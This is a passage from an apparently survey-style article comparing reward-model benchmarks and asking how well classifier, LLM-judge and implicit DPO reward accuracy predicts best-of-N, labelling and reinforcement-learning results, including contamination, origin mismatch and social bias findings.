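Older maths and code items can also flatter classifiers. *RightDiff*, which introduces a judge that lists the differences between two answers before choosing, gives results for several models on both RewardBench and RM-Bench. ArmoRM leads on RewardBench with 90.4, ahead of GPT-4o with 86.7. On RM-Bench the new judge leads with 76.1, and ArmoRM is the best classifier with 67.7. (ArmoRM's 90.4 is no real improvement on its 89.0 from 2024, because the newer figure leaves out Prior Sets.)

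ArmoRM scores 97.3% on RewardBench's Reasoning section but only 57.5% on maths and 53.1% on code in RM-Bench. Tan and colleagues suspect that some near-perfect reasoning scores on RewardBench arose because classifiers had trained on the datasets that the test items came from. The drop alone doesn't prove this contamination, because RM-Bench is also designed to be harder. But Reasoning contributes 2.3 of the 3.7 points by which ArmoRM leads GPT-4o on RewardBench, so contamination there could make ArmoRM look much stronger than it would on new problems.

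### One language model as four different judges

A judge's score depends heavily on how the tester extracts it, even with the same model and the same items. *RMGAP* tests Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in four ways.

| How the score is computed | Pairs | Best of four |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "YES" when asked whether an answer is good | 66.8 | 43.8 |
| Weighted log-probability of the answer itself (EndoRM) | 61.3 | 37.2 |
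| Written ranking of all four answers | 58.2 | 36.8 |
| Written rating from 1 to 10 | 43.8 | 20.0 |

The range on pairs is 23 points, larger than the gap between the best classifier and the best DPO model. Written ratings score below guessing, probably because they often tie and this benchmark counts a tie as a miss. The tester also assigns a 5 when it finds no rating in the judge's reply, which produces more ties.

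*RMGAP* also checked whether a model ranks all four answers in the same order for three wordings of one prompt. The best classifier did so 58.0% of the time and Qwen3-235B, the best judge, only 16.3%, although their average accuracy is the same. Some of the judge's inconsistency may come from answer order instead of wording, because the test shuffles the answers before the judge sees them. Either way, a developer who used this judge to rank answers would often get a different ranking after a small change that shouldn't matter.

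### Implicit rewards have nearly disappeared from the tables

Of the benchmarks published since RewardBench and discussed here, only RM-Bench and *RMGAP* report scores for DPO models. JudgeBench, RMB and *Personalized RewardBench* don't test any. RewardBench 2 covers more than 100 reward models, but none of its 21 top models is an implicit reward model. *RightDiff* and *RRC*, both from 2026, also compare only classifiers and judges. These papers are too few to show how common the omission is, but they provide little recent evidence about implicit DPO reward models.

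*RMGAP* tests only two implicit rewards among its 24 configurations, Tülu 3 8B DPO and Zephyr 7B Beta. Both are older than the leading classifiers. Zephyr dates from 2023 and Tülu 3 from 2024, while Skywork released its second series in 2025. The best classifier beats the best DPO model by 14.6 points on pairs, but the two also differ in age and probably in training data.

Two reward models that *RMGAP* describes as sharing a backbone allow a fairer comparison. Ai2's Tülu 3 8B classifier gets 62.7% of pairs right and Tülu 3 8B DPO gets 55.4%. The classifier leads in all four domains, by 5 to 9 points. With the same base model, the gap is half the original. The remaining 7.3 points are still more than the 3% by which implicit rewards trailed on average on unfamiliar data in Lin and colleagues' experiments, though this is a single pair of models on one unusual benchmark.

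The Tülu DPO model's rankings are steady, although its accuracy is close to guessing. It ranks the four answers identically for all three wordings 58.8% of the time, about as often as the best classifier. A score that depends mostly on the answer and little on the prompt would produce this combination. The benchmark paper doesn't test this explanation, but it could be tested by checking how often the model ranks the four answers in the same order for prompts that ask for different styles.

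Not every classifier beats the implicit rewards. RM-Mistral-7B scored 79.3 on RewardBench, ahead of every DPO model there, but on *RMGAP* it gets 50.0% of pairs right, which is the same as guessing and lower than both DPO models. Something it learned in training evidently helped on RewardBench but doesn't help when the right answer changes with the prompt.

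## Whether a higher score means a more useful reward model

A benchmark score helps a developer only if it predicts how much the reward model will improve a language model's output. Developers use reward models for best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning. They also use them to rank new answers, then turn the rankings into preference pairs for further training.

### What accuracy leaves out

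Best-of-N and labelling depend only on the order of the scores, which is also what accuracy measures. Reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, has the policy write a group of answers to each prompt and gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for answers with a negative one. The table shows two made-up reward models that rank four answers in the same order.

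| Answer | First model's score | Advantage | Second model's score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 3 | 1.34 | 3 | 1.73 |
| Second | 2 | 0.45 | 0.2 | −0.50 |
| Third | 1 | −0.45 | 0.1 | −0.58 |
| Worst | 0 | −1.34 | 0 | −0.66 |

Both models are 100% accurate on these answers and pick the same best-of-four answer. But training with the first model makes the policy write answers like the second-best one more often, while training with the second model makes it write them less often.

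Accuracy also depends on which language models wrote the answers. Most benchmarks mix answers from several models, while a reward model in use scores answers from a single policy. In reinforcement learning, that policy changes as it trains, so the reward model soon has to score answers unlike those it learned from. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, training makes the policy produce more answers of that kind.

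### Best-of-16 with 113 reward models

Malik and colleagues tested how well RewardBench 2 predicts best-of-N results. They used Tülu 3 8B SFT, a model not yet trained on preferences, to generate 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests of maths, code, knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. Each of 113 reward models then scored the answers, and the researchers graded only the one it scored highest for each prompt.

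The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a linear correlation of 0.87 with their average scores on the seven tests. Factuality scores predicted the test results best. Maths scores predicted maths and coding results well. Focus and Ties scores were less predictive, probably because none of the seven tests measures those skills directly.

Malik and colleagues deliberately used a fairly weak generator for this result. When they tried stronger models, too many of the 16 answers were correct, so the choice of reward model mattered less. The benchmark is therefore probably less useful for choosing a reward model when a developer's language model is strong.

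### PPO and shared origin

For reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues used PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO that trains a second model to estimate the expected reward. They trained Tülu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models, all classifiers, and measured the resulting policies on nine tests. Before PPO, Tülu 3 8B SFT averaged 54.1 on these tests.

| Classifiers | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
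|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tülu, trained on Tülu data with or without Skywork data | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tülu, trained on reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tülu, trained on Skywork data only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The nine classifiers in the first row differ by 19 points on RewardBench 2, but their policies score within 1.2 points of each other. The best policy came from a classifier that scored only 55.6. The benchmark scores were useful for spotting the deliberately bad classifiers, but not for choosing among the decent ones.

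The three classifiers built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct have the highest benchmark scores and the best results in best-of-16, but as rewards for PPO they improved the policy by at most 2.3 points, compared with at least 5.4 for the first group. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the reward model and the policy having different origins. Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model, so differences in later training were enough to cause the problem. The two classifiers trained only on Skywork data had a milder version of the problem, which the researchers attribute to a mismatch between the classifiers' training prompts and the PPO prompts.

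The cause of the origin effect remains unclear. Tülu 3 8B SFT generated the answers for best-of-16 and was also the starting policy for PPO, so the Llama-based classifiers could evidently rank its answers well, at least on the test prompts. The effect may come from the gaps between the scores the classifiers assign, or from how they score the new kinds of answers that appear during training.

Over all 17 classifiers, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results is 0.72. Without the three deliberately bad classifiers, it is −0.72, because the mismatched classifiers then have most of the top benchmark scores. The same exclusion lowers the correlation with best-of-16 results from 0.92 to 0.66. (These correlations were calculated from the published results.) A few very bad models can make a benchmark look much more predictive than it is for the models a developer would consider.

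Other benchmarks have the same problem. On the first RewardBench, all five mismatched classifiers score higher than any of the other 12. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to a model from their policy's own lineage, instead of downloading the finished reward model.

If the origin effect also applied to the other families, it would distort comparisons between them. An implicit DPO reward can easily share its origin with the policy, because both can start from the same model, while a large commercial judge seldom does. A leaderboard would then underrate the implicit reward and overrate the judge for use in reinforcement learning, but the PPO experiment tested neither.

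### Labelling new data

Lin and colleagues compared a classifier and an implicit reward as labellers in iterative DPO. In each round, the policy generates answers to new prompts, a reward model ranks them, and DPO trains the policy on the resulting pairs. The policy was the instruction-tuned Gemma-2B, which they first trained with ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback. They trained the classifier on the same data and derived the implicit reward from the DPO policy.

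The table gives the policy's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, adjusted for answer length.

| Source of the labels | Original model | After ordinary DPO | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 5.88% | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
| Implicit reward | 5.88% | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

The two extra rounds added 3.8 points with labels from the classifier and 1.0 with labels from the implicit reward. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the classifier's higher accuracy on unfamiliar data, since both the prompts and the policy change during the procedure.

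The implicit reward may also give the policy less new information. It comes from the policy that is about to be trained, so its labels repeat the rankings of that policy's own reward. A separately trained classifier can rank answers differently and correct the policy's mistakes. If this explanation is right, the implicit reward would be at a disadvantage even if it were as accurate as the classifier. Lin and colleagues didn't test this, but one way to do so would be to label the answers with the implicit reward of a different DPO model.

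The experiment is small, covering one 2-billion-parameter model, and its win rates have no error bars. It is still useful because it measures the quality of the policy that results from each kind of reward model, which accuracy on fixed pairs can't show.

### Why the gaps between scores matter

A simple case shows how the size of a reward gap affects training. Suppose a policy can write only two answers, A and B, and writes A with probability p = σ(θ), where θ is the number that training adjusts. The average reward is p × r_A + (1 − p) × r_B, and its slope with respect to θ is

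p × (1 − p) × (r_A − r_B)

Training moves θ in proportion to this slope. If p is 0.5, a reward model with a gap of 1 between the two rewards gives a slope of 0.25, and one with a gap of 0.1 gives a slope of 0.025. Both models rank A first, but with the same step size, training with the second moves θ a tenth as far.

Razin and colleagues cite proofs from their earlier work that low reward variance slows this kind of training. The variance is half the average squared gap between the rewards of two answers drawn independently from the policy.

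They therefore compared the average reward gap between the two answers in a test pair, ignoring which answer scored higher. Because every reward model has its own scale, they divided each model's gaps by the standard deviation of its rewards on the test set. The classifiers had larger gaps in every category.

| Training data | Test data | Classifier's gap | Implicit reward's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
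| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 1.01 | 0.81 |
| UltraFeedback | New wording | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| UltraFeedback | New domain | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 1.60 | 1.38 |
| RewardMATH | New wording | 1.67 | 1.04 |
| RewardMATH | New domain | 0.76 | 0.60 |

In the third row, the implicit reward is about 10 points more accurate than the classifier, but a developer who looked at the gaps would choose the classifier. Razin and colleagues didn't train policies with these reward models, so we don't know which would have worked better.

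A larger gap isn't always an advantage. The measure also counts gaps in the wrong direction, and a reward model that scores bad answers far above good ones would make a policy learn the bad answers faster. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group, which removes much of the benefit of a larger scale.

Razin and colleagues' adjustment for scale may also affect the comparison. Suppose one reward model scores two answers to one prompt 1 and 0, and two answers to another prompt 11 and 10. A second model scores both pairs 1 and 0. Every gap is 1, but the standard deviation of all four scores is about 5 for the first model and 0.5 for the second, so dividing by it gives adjusted gaps of 0.2 and 2. A reward that varies a lot between prompts therefore appears to have small gaps, although reinforcement learning mainly compares answers to the same prompt. Dividing by the variation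 within prompts instead would show how much of the classifier's lead remains.

### Turning a judge's verdict into a reward

To use a pairwise judge in reinforcement learning, a developer has to construct a score for each answer. A common method takes the policy's most likely answer as a fixed opponent and rewards every other answer with the judge's probability that it beats that opponent.

*RRC* found that using a judge's verdict probabilities as rewards loses most of the judge's advantage over a classifier. Its judges ranked answers better than its classifiers did, but policies trained with the judges were only slightly better than those trained with the classifiers, and worse on some tests. The table shows results for reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The policy started from the same model, was trained with GRPO, and reasoned before answering.

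| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 55.4 | 38.8 |
| Classifier | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 42.0 |
| Judge, verdict probability | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 51.4 | 41.2 |
| Judge, wins against the policy's other answers | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 46.4 |
| Judge, wins against fixed answers | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 55.4 | 47.8 |
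| Judge, wins against fixed answers, eight votes each | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 | 56.9 | 48.6 |

One reason is that a judge that reasons first is usually almost certain by the time it writes its verdict. If five of eight answers beat the opponent, all five may get a reward close to 1, and the differences between them disappear. The probability also measures the judge's confidence, which doesn't have to match how much better an answer is. Removing the written reasoning makes the probabilities less extreme, but this helped little.

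*RRC* proposes counting wins instead of using verdict probabilities as rewards. In one version, the judge compares the policy's answers to a prompt with each other, and each answer's reward is proportional to the number of others it beats. In the other, the judge compares each answer with a fixed set of answers from a reference policy, called anchors. Both versions did better than verdict probabilities on all five tests. The gain on MATH-500 is especially informative because its answers can be checked, so the policy can't have improved merely by learning to produce answers that a judge scores highly.

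Counting wins doesn't always preserve how much better one answer is than another. If a judge ranks eight answers consistently, they get 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 0 wins, whether the best answer is slightly or vastly better than the second. Comparing each answer with a fixed set can preserve more of this information, because more of the fixed answers will usually fall between two answers of very different quality than between two similar ones. This may be why the second version tends to do slightly better, although *RRC* attributes the improvement to the stability of opponents that don't change during training.

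The remedy also needs much more computation. Scoring eight answers against eight fixed ones takes 64 verdicts, and voting eight times on each takes 512, while a classifier needs eight scores. The published comparison has no control that converts the classifier's scores into wins in the same way, so some of the gain could come from the new form of the reward instead of the judge's better rankings.

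### High scores and social bias

A reward model can also score well yet favour answers its developer doesn't want. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 27 reward models on safety, moral judgment and social stereotypes. One of the tests, StereoSet, gives a short context with two continuations, one that fits a stereotype and one that reverses it.

Skywork's second 8B classifier built on Llama 3.1, which scores 92.8 on RewardBench, ranked the stereotype higher in 64% of the pairs about gender, 58% of those about professions, 43% of those about race and 40% of those about religion. The overall figure of 51% looks neutral only because these opposite tendencies cancel out. (The percentages are converted from published log-odds.) ArmoRM, which scores 90.5 on RewardBench, ranked the gender stereotype higher in 67% of pairs but showed almost no preference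 between male and female pronouns in another test.

For the 24 models with a RewardBench score, Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared the benchmark's ranking with the rankings on their own tests. The correlation was 0.80 for average accuracy on safety and ethics, 0.56 for avoiding racial stereotypes and 0.52 for avoiding religious ones. For gender, the correlation was −0.37 and wasn't statistically significant, so a developer can't use a high RewardBench score as evidence that a reward model is free of gender bias.

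The size of these biases depends partly on the prompt. Adding an explicit instruction to complete the text changed between 9% and 32% of the decisions in the pronoun test. Ghazaryan and Dönmez didn't train any policies, so they don't show how much of the bias a policy would learn.

Raw scores from different models aren't comparable. In the study's pronoun test, the average gap between male and female versions of a sentence about an occupation was 26.975 for the classifier Eurus-RM-7B and 0.002 for ArmoRM. This doesn't mean Eurus is more than 10,000 times as biased, because multiplying all of ArmoRM's scores by 10,000 would remove most of the difference between the two figures without changing a single ranking. Ghazaryan and Dönmez therefore compare models by how often each version scores higher, which doesn't depend on the scale.

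### The same accuracy in three families

Malik and colleagues report a single best-of-16 correlation across all 113 reward models, without separate figures for classifiers, judges and implicit rewards. They trained 120 classifiers for the project, so classifiers probably make up most of the 113. A few judges could therefore depart from the overall trend without lowering the correlation much.

Pooling families can also make a correlation stronger than it is within each family. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez left out the 11 DPO models, the correlation between RewardBench and accuracy on safety and ethics fell from 0.80 to 0.48 and was no longer statistically significant. Part of the original correlation came from the difference between DPO models and the rest. The correlations for race and religion rose to 0.73 and 0.70, so separating the families can raise or lower a correlation.

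Benchmark accuracy is most directly informative for a classifier, because the benchmark tests the same score that a developer uses for best-of-N, labelling and reinforcement learning. The PPO results show that even a classifier's accuracy isn't enough to predict how well training will go.

For a pairwise judge, accuracy measures single verdicts. Choosing the best of several answers takes many verdicts, and these can contradict each other. A judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which is impossible for a classifier. In reinforcement learning, the judge's usefulness depends heavily on how the developer turns verdicts into rewards, which the benchmark doesn't test.

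An implicit reward's accuracy should predict its usefulness for best-of-N about as well as a classifier's does. In the only direct comparison on labelling, the classifier outperformed the implicit reward by more than a small difference in accuracy would suggest. None of these studies used an implicit reward in reinforcement learning.

An accuracy of 70% therefore means the same success rate on the benchmark's pairs for all three families, but policies trained with them may not improve equally. Researchers could test how much the type of reward model matters by building a classifier, a judge and an implicit reward from one language model, matching their accuracy on the same pairs, and training the same policy with each.
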